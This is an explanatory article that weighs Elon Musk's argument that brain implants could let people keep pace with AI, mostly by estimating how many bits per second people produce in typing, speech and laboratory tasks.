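# Brain implants and human-AI integration: how fast people can communicate, and whether a direct link would change human intelligence

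## What is the claim that brain implants could let people keep up with AI?

A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device that turns brain activity into commands or text, stimulates the brain to send signals into it, or does both. Most people who have received these implants have paralysis or another neurological injury, and the devices restore some of their lost abilities. Some technologists want to use BCIs more broadly. Elon Musk, who founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016, argues that people exchange information with computers so slowly that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will leave them behind, and that a fast enough link between brain and machine could prevent this. Sam Altman, who runs the AI company OpenAI, has also written in favour of a "merge" between people and machines, though for different reasons.

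Musk makes his case in terms from communications engineering, and much of the disagreement about it arises because people use the word "bandwidth" for several different quantities.

### Recording from the brain and stimulating it

Neurons, the brain's signalling cells, communicate largely through brief electrical pulses, which an electrode can detect if it is close enough. Ashlee Vance's LIFE magazine story *The Merge* (2026) describes Neuralink's first implant in a person. In January 2024, a surgeon in Phoenix removed a circular piece of skull from Noland Arbaugh, who had been paralysed from the neck down in an accident. A robot then sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, a region that controls movement. A roughly coin-sized unit sends the signals wirelessly to a computer, where a decoder (the algorithm that turns recorded brain activity into movements, letters, words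 or sounds) converts them into cursor movements. Users learn to steer the cursor by imagining hand movements, according to NDTV Profit's *Neuralink Working On Technologies That Could Alter How People Perceive And Interact* (2026).

Arbaugh's implant carries signals out of his brain but not into it. He gets feedback through his eyes, by looking at the screen, and corrects the cursor. This is a narrower link than Vance suggests when he writes of Arbaugh as someone with AI fused into his brain.

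Stimulation works in the opposite direction from recording, using electrodes to deliver current that makes nearby neurons fire. Neuralink's planned Blindsight implant would do this in the visual cortex, so that people who have lost both eyes or their optic nerves could see something. Skill at recording does not carry over to stimulation, because a stimulating system has to produce activity that the person can use as a sight, a sound or a touch, rather than interpret what neurons are already doing.

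### Bits and entropy

A bit is the information gained by learning which of two equally likely possibilities is true. A choice from a menu of eight equally likely options carries 3 bits, because identifying it takes three yes-or-no questions, each of which halves the remaining options. In general, a choice among N equally likely options carries log₂ N bits.

Real users seldom pick every option equally often. Entropy is the average number of bits needed to specify a message, given how predictable such messages are. It is the sum of −p log₂ p over all the options, where p is the probability of each option. If a user picks one favourite from the menu half the time and splits the other half evenly among the remaining seven options, the entropy drops from 3 bits to about 2.4. When the user always picks the favourite, the entropy is zero, and the picks convey no information at any speed.

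The same reasoning gives a rate for typing. Jiang (2026) explains in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that this rate can be estimated from the number of characters a person types per second and the entropy of the character sequence. Pressing a different key counts because it changes the text, but pressing the same key harder or blinking between keystrokes does not. The result is the measure most needed in this literature, behavioural throughput, which is the rate in bits per second at which a person makes choices that matter to the task.

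### Three quantities that go by the name of bandwidth

Jiang, a biomedical engineer at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, separates three levels for measuring a BCI. Interface capacity is how much neural signal the device can record or stimulate, whatever the signal means to the person. It depends on factors such as the number of electrodes and their spatial and temporal resolution. Decodable information is what an algorithm can reliably tell from that signal about the person's intention or state. The third level is again behavioural throughput, which is what the person actually chooses and expresses.

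A hypothetical implant shows how far apart the levels can be. It has 1,000 electrodes and measures each one 20,000 times a second, at 10 bits per measurement, so its interface capacity is 200 million bits per second. Twice a second, its decoder identifies without error which of eight equally likely directions the user is inclined to move a cursor in, which gives 6 bits per second of decodable information. If the user, on reflection, wants and confirms only one of the two movements each second, the expressed rate is 3 bits per second. An engineer could truthfully advertise the interface capacity even though the user would notice only the expressed rate.

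Decoding would differ from expression even if decoders made no errors. A word may become active in the brain's language system as one of several candidates before the speaker drops it, and a person may prepare an action and then cancel it. A good enough decoder could detect both. According to Jiang, neither is yet the person's communication, because the person has not selected, recognised and authorised it. Public accounts of BCIs often assume that expression will rise in step with interface capacity, which Jiang disputes.

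### From Licklider to Neuralink

The hope of a tight coupling between minds and computers goes back at least to the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, whose *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) predicted a partnership that would think "as no human brain has ever thought". In 1957 he recorded his own working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He spent hours putting other people's measurements into comparable form and plotting graphs, and then saw the answer in seconds. He thought machines could take over the clerical work. He described people as "noisy, narrow-band devices" whose nervous systems ran very many channels in parallel, and computers as fast and accurate but limited to one or a few operations at a time.

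Licklider thus noted the contrast in speed that Musk would later stress, but he drew different conclusions from it. A large computer of 1960 was too fast and too expensive to work with only one person, so he wanted many people to share it. He complained that most computers offered no faster way to communicate than an electric typewriter. He proposed a surface on which person and machine could both draw and write, large wall displays for teams, and speech recognition with a vocabulary of about 2,000 words, but no implant. He thought the difference between human and computer languages might be a more serious obstacle than speed, because people give one another goals, whereas computers needed instructions for every step. People would set the goals in the partnership, "at least in the early years". He was willing to concede that machines would eventually dominate thinking, and he valued the partnership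 for the period before then, which he guessed might last 10, 15 or 500 years.

Musk's version makes the interim arrangement permanent and puts the link inside the skull. The writer Tim Urban described it at length in 2017 in Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain’s Magical Future*. Futurism's *Here’s Everything You Need to Know about Elon Musk’s Human/AI Brain Merge* summarised the picture of the brain behind it. In this picture, one layer, the limbic system, handles emotion and drives, and a second, the cortex, reasons and plans. Phones and computers already form a third, "a digital tertiary layer", but people lack a good connection to it. GeekWire's *Brain-computer interface* quoted Musk telling Urban that without a good connection, people would end up useless or "like a pet", and that the alternative was to become symbiotic with AI and merge with it. Musk went further in a television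 interview with Axios, saying that people must merge with machines to overcome the "existential threat" of AI.

In an August 2024 conversation that the podcaster Lex Fridman published as *Transcript for Elon Musk*, Musk said that a person communicates less than one bit per second averaged over a whole day. He reasoned that a day has 86,400 seconds and nobody produces 86,400 tokens (words or pieces of words) in that time. This counts tokens, not bits, and a word chosen from a vocabulary of thousands usually carries more than one bit. He also described conversation as lossy compression, in which a speaker reduces a concept to a few syllables and hopes that the listener will reconstruct something similar. For an AI that can communicate at terabits per second, he said, this would be "like talking to a tree". He expected implants to reach 100 and then 1,000 bits per second, and perhaps a megabit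 (a million bits) per second within about five years.

In the same conversation, Musk made two qualifications that his shorter statements tend to leave out. He said compression may be good for thinking, because it forces people to find what is essential in an idea, and he expected people with a higher data rate to become more verbose. He also put medical use first. Neuralink would begin with patients whose nervous systems are damaged, since they have more to gain and so better reason to accept the risk of surgery. It would consider healthy people only after thousands had used the device for years with minimal risk. Even so, he wanted paralysed users to communicate faster than people ordinarily can. That would be enhancement, which means raising an ability above what the person had when healthy, rather than restoring a lost one.

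PC Gamer highlighted Musk's remark that he came to the idea of a human data rate while thinking about AI safety. He returned to the subject on September 23, 2026, in an interview with 央视财经 (2026), the finance channel of China's state broadcaster CCTV. Asked which fields he would now add to his list of the most important ones, Musk named biological enhancement and pointed to Neuralink. He said that people's output peaks at only about 100 bits per second. Their input is much higher because of vision, perhaps one megabit per second or a few, a figure he called disputed. Computers exchange trillions of bits per second. On these numbers, a person can take in about ten thousand times as much as they can put out, and a link between computers running at one trillion bits per second is ten billion times as fast as a person's peak output. He said that communication between people and AI would be too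 slow even if AI were friendly and willing to serve, and that anything that speeds up human communication would improve alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what people intend. The tree appears again in *下一个10年押注人类带宽 马斯克布局生物增强*, a report of the interview published the same day by 每日经济新闻 (2026).

His figure for human output went from under one bit per second in 2024 to about 100 in 2026. The figures are consistent because the first is an average over a whole day, including sleep, and the second is a peak. Both are far below the rates machines reach.

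In *The Merge* (2017), Altman gives a different reason for people to merge with AI. He worries that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, so he thinks it would be better to have one team whose members care about one another. He calls a merge "probably our best-case scenario" and says it might take the form of electrodes in the brain or a very close friendship with a chatbot. He argues that it has already begun, because phones direct people's days, social media feeds shape their moods, and people and algorithms change each other. He expects superhuman AI, genetic enhancement and brain-machine interfaces all to arrive unless humanity destroys itself first. The essay doesn't give a figure for human output or complain about typing.

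Altman later said that he would like to think something and have ChatGPT respond, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Bets on Mind-Reading Tech*. He added that he might want the link to be "read-only" and that he would not have anything sewn to his brain. OpenAI and Altman have since backed Merge Labs, which has $252 million in funding, according to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take*.

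### The bandwidth argument

Neither man sets the case out step by step. Put in order, the claim that a faster brain link would let people keep up with AI and keep it safe needs five premises:

1. Human output is very slow beside that of machines.
2. The limit lies in the hands and mouth, not in thought.
3. An implant can carry far more, both out of the brain and into it.
4. With such a link, a person plus an AI would be about as capable as the AI.
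5. This would keep AI safe and people in charge.

The first three premises concern communication. Premise 2 is especially important among them because a faster channel helps only if there is more information waiting to be sent. Premise 4 concerns ability rather than speed. Someone could accept the first three premises and still reject it, because a person might exchange a million bits per second with an AI and contribute little to the result. Premise 5 goes further still, since a capable combination of person and machine may not be safe, and the person may not be the one making the decisions.

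Musk asserts premises 1 and 3 explicitly, with numbers. He implies premise 2 when he describes compressing a full concept into a few syllables, and when he says he expects that an implant could go far beyond speech and typing. But he also says that much of the brain's own work is this compression, which means that part of the work happens in thought rather than in speaking. He supports premise 4 only loosely as it is worded above. He says that people must merge or fall behind, which suggests that merged people would keep pace, but when Fridman asked what use a superintelligent species would have for humans, Musk answered that they might be a source of will. On that view, the limbic system supplies the wants, the cortex serves it, and the far more capable digital layer serves both. The person would need only to direct the AI, not match its ability. Musk asserted premise 5 strongly to Axios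 but more mildly to CCTV, where he claimed that alignment would improve but not that it would be solved.

In his essay, Altman asserts something close to premise 5 and little of the rest. He predicts that brain-machine interfaces will come but doesn't say how much information they will carry, and the read-only link he later described would cover only the outward half of premise 3, from brain to computer. He also doesn't claim that a merged person would equal an AI. He hopes people will be safe because they and AI are on the same team, which is a weaker promise than people staying in charge, and this hope doesn't depend on faster communication. His definition of a merge would include a close friendship with a chatbot, even if the person typed every message.

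## How many bits per second does a person produce?

The first premise of the bandwidth argument is that people produce information much more slowly than machines do. Any figure in bits per second depends on which differences in behaviour count as output and how well an observer could have predicted them. Researchers have made different assumptions about both, and their estimates range from about 5 to 50 bits per second.

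### From actions to bits

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, describe a general method for measuring this rate. An observer cuts a person's behaviour into one-second snippets and treats each as an action. The observer then lists the different actions, estimates the probability of each, and computes the entropy in bits. For one-second snippets, the result is already in bits per second. For longer stretches, the observer divides the entropy by the time taken.

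Making the list is difficult. If the observer measures the scratching of a toe in microns instead of centimetres, one movement becomes thousands of distinguishable ones and the entropy rises, though the person is doing nothing more. Zheng and Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, avoid this problem by fixing a task and counting only the differences that affect its outcome. In typing, for example, holding a key for 91 or 92 milliseconds counts as the same action.

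Mistakes reduce the total. The information conveyed is I = H(A) − H(A|C), where H(A) is the entropy of the actions and H(A|C) is the noise, the part that remains unpredictable even to someone who knows the task and everything the person has done so far. The noise is zero for a flawless performer, because the task dictates every action. Suppose a person chooses between two equally likely keys and hits the wrong one a tenth of the time. Each press has 1 bit of entropy, of which 0.47 is noise, so it conveys only 0.53 bits. A 10 per cent error rate removes nearly half the information because someone reading the output can't tell which presses are wrong.

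Meister gives a simpler version in The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*. He estimates that a typist could type about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second. Picking one of them takes about 10 bits, since 2 multiplied by itself ten times is 1,024.

### A typist at 120 words a minute

An advanced typist produces about 120 words a minute. At five characters per word, that is 600 characters a minute, or 10 a second. The number of bits per second depends on how many bits of information each character carries.

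At 10 characters per second, a file that stores each character in 8 bits grows by 80 bits every second. But 8 bits can distinguish 256 symbols, and ordinary prose needs far fewer. If it used only 26 letters and a space, all equally likely, each character would carry log₂ 27, or about 4.75 bits, and the rate would fall to about 48 bits per second. This is still too high, because English letters are far from equally likely. A "u" nearly always follows a "q", and a reader who sees "the next let" can guess the rest of the word.

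Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, measured this predictability in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951). He had a person guess a passage one letter at a time and counted the guesses each letter took. From the counts, he estimated that the entropy of English is between about 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character when the person can see the previous 100 letters. At the usual round figure of 1 bit per character, the typist produces 10 bits per second, and Shannon's bounds give a range of 6 to 13.

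The lowest of the three answers is the relevant one because bits measure how much uncertainty a keystroke removes. If the reader already knows which letter comes next, typing it adds no information. A compression program that could predict English text as well as Shannon could would send the typist's page at about 1 bit per character, and the recipient could restore every letter, so the other 70 bits per second in the stored file are redundant.

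The figure of 48 bits per second assumes that a typist making ten keystrokes a second can choose freely among 27 options each time. Zheng and Meister argue that she can't do this at full speed, because expert typists rely on the redundancy of the language and slow down sharply when copying random letters. At 4.75 bits a letter, a typist who slowed to two random letters a second would still produce about 10 bits per second.

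Most people type much more slowly than this. According to The New York Times (2024), Finnish researchers who analysed 136 million keystrokes from 168,000 volunteers found an average of 51 words a minute, or about 4 bits per second. Zheng and Meister's typist is also copying text, whereas a person composing an email usually has to stop and think about what to say.

### Choice reactions and aimed movements

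Psychologists began measuring human performance in bits soon after Shannon published his theory in 1948. In 1952 W. E. Hick sat participants in front of a set of lamps, each with its own key. The lamps came on in random order, and participants had to press the matching key as quickly as possible. Hick varied the number of lamps from two to ten and found that reaction time rose with the logarithm of that number. This relation, now called Hick's law, is usually written T = a + b log₂ N, where N is the number of equally likely options, a is the time for everything that doesn't depend on N, and b is the extra time for each additional bit, or each doubling of N. The rate of processing is 1/b. Ray Hyman repeated the experiment in 1953 with the choices expressed in bits and found that reaction time rose in a straight line, by about a fifth of a second per bit, which is a rate of about 5 bits per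 second.

Hick had tested how quickly people choose a response. In 1954 Paul Fitts tested mainly how quickly they carry out a movement. His participants moved a hand back and forth as fast as they could between two targets whose positions they already knew, for example by tapping two plates with a stylus. The task was hard because the movements had to be precise. Fitts defined an index of difficulty, log₂(2A/W), where A is the distance between the targets and W is their width, and divided it by the time per movement to get a rate in bits per second. If the targets are 16 centimetres apart and 2 centimetres wide, the index is log₂ 16, or 4 bits, and a person who takes 0.4 seconds per movement works at 10 bits per second. Practised participants, working in bursts of about 20 seconds, reached 10 to 12 bits per second in all four of the tasks Fitts tried.

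Engineers still use Fitts's measure to compare ways of controlling a computer, but the rate can change substantially with how they count failures. *Is User Calibration Still Necessary for Continuous Myoelectric Control?* (2026), a comparison of controllers that respond to electrical signals from muscles, gives three versions of throughput. The first counts only the targets that the user reached. The second replaces the nominal difficulty with one based on how widely the user's endpoints scattered. The third counts each missed target as if it had taken the full 8 seconds allowed. If a user reaches half of a set of 4-bit targets in 2 seconds each and misses the rest, the first version gives 2 bits per second and the third gives 1.25. Implant makers must also choose how to count failures when they score their devices.

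Hick and Fitts both concluded that the rate stays about the same whether a task is easy or hard. Lam and Zénon (2021), in *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, found that the rate varied when they replaced separate trials with continuous movement. Eleven people used a joystick to follow a target that moved along a line, with a more predictable path in some conditions than in others. People can follow a regular path partly from memory, so Lam and Zénon separated this anticipation from the corrections people made in response to what they had just seen, which for most of them came about a quarter of a second later. Only the corrections counted as real-time processing, and they amounted to about 1 bit per second for the most predictable paths and 12 for the least predictable. These results suggest that people work harder when the task rewards it, and that the figures near 10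 bits per second describe people who are making an effort.

### The survey behind the figure of 10 bits per second

Zheng and Meister collected results from psychology, engineering, competitive gaming and memory contests and converted them all into bits per second, without doing any experiments of their own.

| Activity | What the rate counts | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 1,467 digits in 5 minutes | 4.9 |
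| Choice reactions | Hick's and Hyman's experiments | about 5 |
| Tetris, top rank | Placements of falling pieces | about 7 |
| Typing English | 10 characters a second at 1 bit each | 10 |
| StarCraft, professional | Keystrokes and clicks in battle | 10 |
| Aimed movements | Fitts's experiments | 10–12 |
| Blindfolded Rubik's cube | 65 bits of cube position in 5.5 seconds of inspection | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | 160 words a minute | about 13 |
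| Memorising a deck of cards | 226 bits of card order in 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 7–9 letters per glance | 28–45 |
| Speech in 17 languages | Syllables | 39 |
| Recognising objects | Drawings named after half a second's view | 30–50 |

The Rubik's cube and card entries are calculated the same way. A cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possible positions, or about 2⁶⁵, so a competitor who looks at one for 5.5 seconds and then solves it blindfolded must have taken in about 65 bits in that time. A shuffled deck has about 2²²⁶ possible orders.

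Two of the table's entries don't match the reasoning that Zheng and Meister give for them. Professional StarCraft players reach 1,000 actions a minute at the height of a battle. At a generous 1 bit per action, that is 16.7 bits per second, which is the figure in the text, but the table lists 10. For Tetris, they count 36 possible placements for each piece (4 orientations in 9 locations) and say that the best players place three or four pieces a second. A choice among 36 options carries 5.2 bits, so the rate should be 16 to 21 bits per second, but the table lists 7. They offer this calculation as an upper bound, since good players seldom regard all 36 placements as equally attractive. The true rate could well be about 7, but the calculation doesn't show that.

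The highest figures, for object recognition and reading, mainly measure how fast people take in information rather than produce it. The object-recognition figure comes from a 1956 experiment by George Sziklai, who showed 50 people a frame of 16 line drawings for half a second. Everybody recognised at least one object, most recognised two, and one person recognised three. If each object is one of 1,000 common nouns, naming it takes about 10 bits, so two in half a second make 40 bits per second. This rate leaves out the time people needed to name what they had seen. The reading figure assumes an unbroken series of glances, each lasting 200 to 250 milliseconds and taking in new letters. Zheng and Meister say that a speed reader can triple the normal pace to about 700 words a minute, which implies that ordinary readers manage some 230 words a minute, or about 20 bits per second.

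Zheng and Meister consider most of their estimates reliable to within a factor of two in either direction, so "10 bits per second" means between 5 and 20. Nearly all their estimates for tasks that involve producing something fall within that range, with speech the exception.

### Why estimates for speech disagree

The figure of 39 bits per second comes from *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* (2019), in which Christophe Coupé and colleagues analysed recordings in 17 languages. They multiplied syllables per second by the average information per syllable. Languages spoken at more syllables per second tend to carry less information in each one, so the information rates were similar. Speech therefore appears to convey information at four times the rate of expert typing.

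Bergey and DeDeo (2024), in *From "um" to "yeah"*, got a third of that figure. They used a large language model to estimate how predictable each word in recorded English conversations was, given the preceding 128 tokens, or more than half a minute of talk. Across nearly 55,000 uninterrupted stretches of twelve words, speakers averaged 4.04 bits per word and 13.2 bits per second.

The two teams gave their predictors very different amounts of context. If a predictor gives a word probability p, the word counts as −log₂ p bits. Bergey and DeDeo use the example of "protein", which is rare in English as a whole, but not in a sentence that recommends eating more fish because it provides healthy protein. A predictor based only on word frequencies might give the word a chance of 1 in 16,384, which is 14 bits. One that also uses the earlier part of the sentence might give it a chance of 1 in 4, which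 is 2 bits. The measured rate would then be one-seventh as high, even though the speaker said the same word in the same time. Coupé and colleagues took only the preceding syllable into account, and acknowledged that the true information rate is lower than their estimate.

Moore (2025), in *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison*, explains the gap differently. He treats 39 bits per second as the rate for speech sounds and 13 as the rate for words, as if the two were measurements of different things. This is hard to accept as the main reason, because the speech engineer Herman Kamper (2026) shows in *On the information rate of phones, syllables and words* that the choice of unit makes no difference under a perfect predictor and matters only because real predictors are imperfect. If "York" always follows "New" in some text, for example, "York" adds no information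 after "New", so counting two words gives the same total as counting the single unit "New York".

Kamper then measured how much they matter, using recordings of people reading English audiobooks. A small neural network with 20 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that a network learns) gave 29.6 bits per second for speech sounds and 28.1 for words. An older statistical method that looks at only the two preceding words gave 31.1, so changing the predictor made more difference than changing the unit. He also tried much larger language models, which work on spelling rather than sounds. On spelled words, the small network gave 27.5 bits per second, a model with 1.5 billion parameters gave 25.9, and one with 3 billion gave 25.3. Better predictors give lower rates because wrong probabilities always produce a higher rate on average than the right ones. All these figures are therefore upper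 limits on the rate a perfect predictor would give.

The estimates still differ, at 25 bits per second for audiobooks and 13 for conversation, although both come from language models with plenty of context. The difference probably comes from the material. Kamper's readers speak about 2.7 words a second, a little slower than the 3.3 of Bergey and DeDeo's speakers, but each of their words carries about 9 bits instead of 4. Novelists choose words that are harder to guess than the ones people use in conversation. Conversation also contains a lot of filler. In Bergey and DeDeo's recordings, "um", "uh" and "like" make up 6 per cent of the words, and more than a tenth of all words carry less than half a bit. Kamper's large models also had unrelated text as context for each utterance, instead of the preceding chapter, so someone who had followed the story could probably have predicted it better.

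Audiobook readers, like the copy typist, pass on words that someone else chose, so 13 bits per second is the better guide to what a person thinks up and says on the spot. Bergey and DeDeo stress that this is an average, not a limit. The standard deviation is about 4.9 bits per second, so a stretch of speech two standard deviations above the mean would run at about 23. Bergey and DeDeo also found that speakers take longer over surprising words, pause before them, and often put an "um" or a "like" in front. A word that follows one of these fillers carries 1.7 bits more than average.

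The same researchers point out a limitation of their method. The real rate is lower than 13 bits per second if people predict one another better than the language model does, from gestures or shared history, and higher for a distracted listener who predicts worse than the model. The information in a spoken sentence therefore depends on what the listener already knows. Old friends can settle an evening's plans in three words. Jiang similarly describes a short sentence as an index into knowledge that two people already share.

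### Posture, balance and other movements

Some neuroscientists object that a survey of tasks leaves out most of what the nervous system does. Britton Sauerbrei of Case Western Reserve University told The New York Times that Zheng and Meister had omitted the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a stumble. He said that including them would give "a vastly higher bit rate". He accepted the result for conscious tasks and memories, calling that argument "pretty airtight".

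In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Matt Angle, who works at the implant company Paradromics, roughly estimates how much higher the rate could be. He takes 14 major groups of joints, allows each only 10 positions, and samples them 10 times a second. Choosing among 10 positions takes log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, so describing the posture takes 14 × 3.32 × 10, or about 465 bits per second. Real joints have far finer positions, and the body has more than 200 independent ways to move.

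Like the typist's 80 bits per second, this figure measures the size of the file and ignores how predictable the contents are. A knee's position now is largely predictable from its position a tenth of a second ago. Suppose that at each sample a joint group has a 90 per cent chance of staying in the same position and otherwise moves to any of the other nine with equal probability. The entropy then falls from 3.32 bits to 0.79, and the total from 465 bits per second to about 110. It would fall further if we also accounted for joints that move together, as hips and knees do in walking. Angle accepts 10 to 50 bits per second for behaviour in tasks, and uses the 465-bit figure to show how much the body can do beyond what the mind selects.

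Zheng and Meister answer that only differences that matter to the task count. This is convincing for typing. A wobble of the wrist that leaves the text unchanged isn't output, and neither is the exact duration of a keystroke. Jiang adds that much precise movement only carries out a choice already made. A skilled solver turning a face of a Rubik's cube makes one choice, which face to turn, and the fingers then grip, steady and correct the cube through practised routines, touch and the cube's mechanics.

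The answer is weaker for walking over rough ground, where keeping one's balance is the task and an ankle correction does decide whether the person succeeds. Such corrections should count under Zheng and Meister's own rule, but no study in their survey measured them. Lam and Zénon's joystick experiment comes closest, and its participants reached 12 bits per second while correcting a single movement along one line. A person who stumbles corrects many joints at once, and if those corrections are even partly independent, the total could be well above 10 bits per second. In Neith's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*, Meister told Caltech's magazine that the survey covered mostly conscious activity. He said unconscious processing in general might be faster in principle, but he knew of no example.

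So Sauerbrei is probably right about the nervous system as a whole, and 10 bits per second isn't a limit on everything it does. This matters much less for the bandwidth argument, because Musk complains that people can't tell a computer what they want quickly enough, and they don't do that by keeping their balance. In Angle's own example, an imaginary carnival game, a player throws a basketball at the left hoop when a screen shows a cat and at the right hoop when it shows a dog. The throw takes vision, touch and continuous control of the arms, but an observer needs only one bit to know which animal the player saw.

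### Where 100 bits per second falls

A reasonable estimate for deliberate output is about 5 to 20 bits per second. The average typist falls just below that range, while expert typists, the laboratory tasks and ordinary conversation fall within it. Carefully written prose, spoken fluently, reaches about 25 bits per second on current estimates. The figure of 39 depends on ignoring nearly all the context a listener has. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory whom Zheng and Meister thank in their paper, described the limit to Scientific American as "roughly the pace of casual typing or conversation".

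The range is probably too low for face-to-face speech. Kamper's estimate and Bergey and DeDeo's are based on sounds or words, and leave out most of what a speaker conveys through tone of voice, facial expression and gesture. A sarcastic tone can reverse the meaning of a sentence, but that takes only one bit. These other signals would have to carry nearly seven times as much information as the words to raise a conversation from 13 bits per second to 100.

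The peak of about 100 bits per second that Musk gave in his CCTV interview is therefore too high. It is at least five times the rates in this range and two and a half times Coupé's estimate. No output rate in Zheng and Meister's survey comes near it. The closest figure they mention is for memory, about 83 bits per second, from a 1970 report of one person who seemed to memorise patterns of 10,000 random dots after viewing each for two minutes. They doubt the report because no follow-up has supported it. Some figures of about 100 are for perception. *The restless brain*, a review of the brain's spontaneous activity, mentions estimates of 100 bits per second or less for conscious awareness, meaning what people see at any moment. Counting the bits used to store typed characters also gives 100 bits per second for someone who types 150 words a minute.

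His 2024 figure of less than one bit per second, averaged over a day, is more plausible than the reasoning he gave for it. Averaging one bit per second means producing 86,400 bits a day. At Bergey and DeDeo's 4.04 bits per word, that is about 21,000 spoken words, or nearly two hours of talking without a break. An expert typist would need 2.4 hours at full speed. Many people produce less than that on most days, though some produce more.

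The error in the peak figure doesn't weaken Musk's first premise, because he overestimated human output. At 10 bits per second, people are ten times further behind machines than he said.

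## Is it the body that is slow, or thought itself?

The second premise of the bandwidth argument is that people think faster than they can type or speak. This is often true of typing. The average typist produces about 4 bits per second and people in conversation about 13, so most people would gain from typing as fast as they talk. But they can reach that speed without an implant by talking to the computer. The premise supports the case for implants only if speech, too, is much slower than thought.

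People reading audiobooks aloud, who don't have to find their own words, reach about 25 bits per second with the same lips and tongue. Part of the gap may come from how researchers estimated the two figures. But the gap, along with speakers' pauses before surprising words, suggests that finding a word often takes longer than saying it.

### Tasks that need little movement

If slow muscles were the limit, people should be much faster at tasks that require hardly any movement. Zheng and Meister looked for such tasks, and their main example is solving a Rubik's Cube blindfolded. In January 2023 an American teenager, Tommy Cherry, set a record of 12.78 seconds, according to The Transmitter. He took in the cube's 65 bits at 11.8 bits per second while inspecting it, then spent about 7.3 seconds turning it blindfolded, at 8.9 bits per second.

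Zheng and Meister argue that if the fingers were a serious obstacle, competitors would spend far less time inspecting the cube than turning it. The two phases take similar times, which is good evidence that faster fingers alone wouldn't help much. But competitors also have to memorise the position and prepare a solution during the inspection, and any of these steps could be the slow one, so the comparison doesn't isolate perception, as they suggest it does.

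Contestants in memory contests don't need to hurry their hands. In "Speed Cards", they look through a shuffled deck for as long as they like, and can begin to recall the order only five minutes after they first saw it. The record holder took in about 18 bits per second. In "5 Minute Binary", where contestants have 15 minutes to write down what they memorised in five, the record is about 5 bits per second. The cube solver has to remember the position for only about 10 seconds and the card player for 300, yet their rates differ by less than a factor of two, so how long they hold the information in memory doesn't seem to matter much. Memorising itself might still be slow, however. People can follow a page of prose far faster than they can learn it by heart, and someone dictating a letter doesn't have to memorise it.

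Of Zheng and Meister's examples, the game of Twenty Questions is the closest to pure thought. A guesser who regularly wins with 20 yes-or-no questions is picking out one thing from 2²⁰, or about a million. If the other player took a few seconds to think of it, the rate was 10 bits per second or less. But nobody timed that player, so the game illustrates the claim without testing it. Someone who thought of something in half a second would reach 40 bits per second by the same reasoning, or less if it was a common choice.

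### Two tasks at once

Psychologists can locate the delay more directly by giving people two tasks and seeing where they interfere with each other. In a typical experiment, a participant hears a tone and says whether it is high or low. Then a letter appears, and the participant presses one of two keys to identify it. The experimenter varies the gap between the tone and the letter. When the gap is long, the participant identifies the letter as quickly as if it were the only task, but when the gap is about a tenth of a second, the response is noticeably slower. Psychologists call this delay the psychological refractory period.

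The participant hears the tone and responds with a word, and sees the letter and responds by pressing a key, so the two tasks don't compete for the same senses or muscles. The most common explanation for the delay, which Harold Pashler set out in a 1994 review that Zheng and Meister cite, is that people can choose only one response at a time. They can perceive the letter while still dealing with the tone, but can't start choosing a key until they have chosen a word.

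Experimenters can check this by making different parts of the second task harder. Dimming the letter makes it take longer to recognise, but if the gap is short, the participant can recognise it while waiting, so the dimming should add little to the final delay. Making the rule linking letters to keys more awkward creates extra work that can't start until the wait is over, so all of the extra time should be added to the delay. Results have usually followed this pattern, which indicates that the queue is at the choice of response.

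Eric Schumacher and colleagues reported in 2001 that some people, after several practice sessions, could perform two easy tasks together with almost no delay. The limit on doing two tasks at once may therefore be weaker for well-learned routines than for new decisions, and most of what a person would want to tell an AI involves new decisions.

How much an implant could raise bandwidth depends on where it connects. If it reads an intended word or movement after the person has chosen it, the person still has to make the choices one by one. The experiment supports the view that people make decisions in sequence, but it doesn't show how many bits each choice can carry, so it doesn't fix the rate at 10 bits per second. Three choices a second among 10 equally likely options make about 10 bits per second, and three among 1,000 make about 30.

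Zheng and Meister find the same one-at-a-time pattern outside the laboratory. A guest at a noisy party can follow only one conversation, although the ear picks up every voice. Chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another, even though examining them in parallel would be a great advantage.

### The capacity of cognitive control

Some psychologists have tried to estimate the limit. In *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016) measured how well people select and prioritise conflicting information. They showed 30 adults one, three or five arrows around a central cross, each pointing left or right. After 0.25, 0.5, 1 or 2 seconds, diamonds replaced the arrows. Participants pressed one of two buttons to show which way most of the arrows pointed. They had to respond within 2.5 seconds after the arrows appeared,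 and were told to put accuracy ahead of speed.

When all five arrows agreed, people were right 96 per cent of the time after a quarter-second view. When the arrows split three to two, people were right only 56 per cent of the time, little better than guessing, and two seconds of viewing raised this only to 75 per cent. They could evidently see the arrows in a quarter of a second and had plenty of time to press a button, but they lacked time to work out the majority.

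Wu and colleagues fitted a model of how people search to these results. In the model, a person facing five arrows picks three at random, answers if all three point the same way, and otherwise picks another three. When all five point the same way, the first pick always succeeds. When three point one way and two the other, only one pick in ten contains three matching arrows, so the person has to scan an average of 30 arrows, counting repeats. The scanning speed that best fitted people's accuracy gave a capacity of 3.45 "bits per second", with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 3.12 to 3.70.

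This figure isn't comparable to Zheng and Meister's, although it looks like a third of theirs. Wu and colleagues define capacity as the base-2 logarithm of the number of arrows scanned per second. A value of 3.45 means about 11 arrows a second, and someone who scanned twice as fast would score only 4.45. Under the usual definition of bits per second, a typist who doubles her speed also doubles her bits per second.

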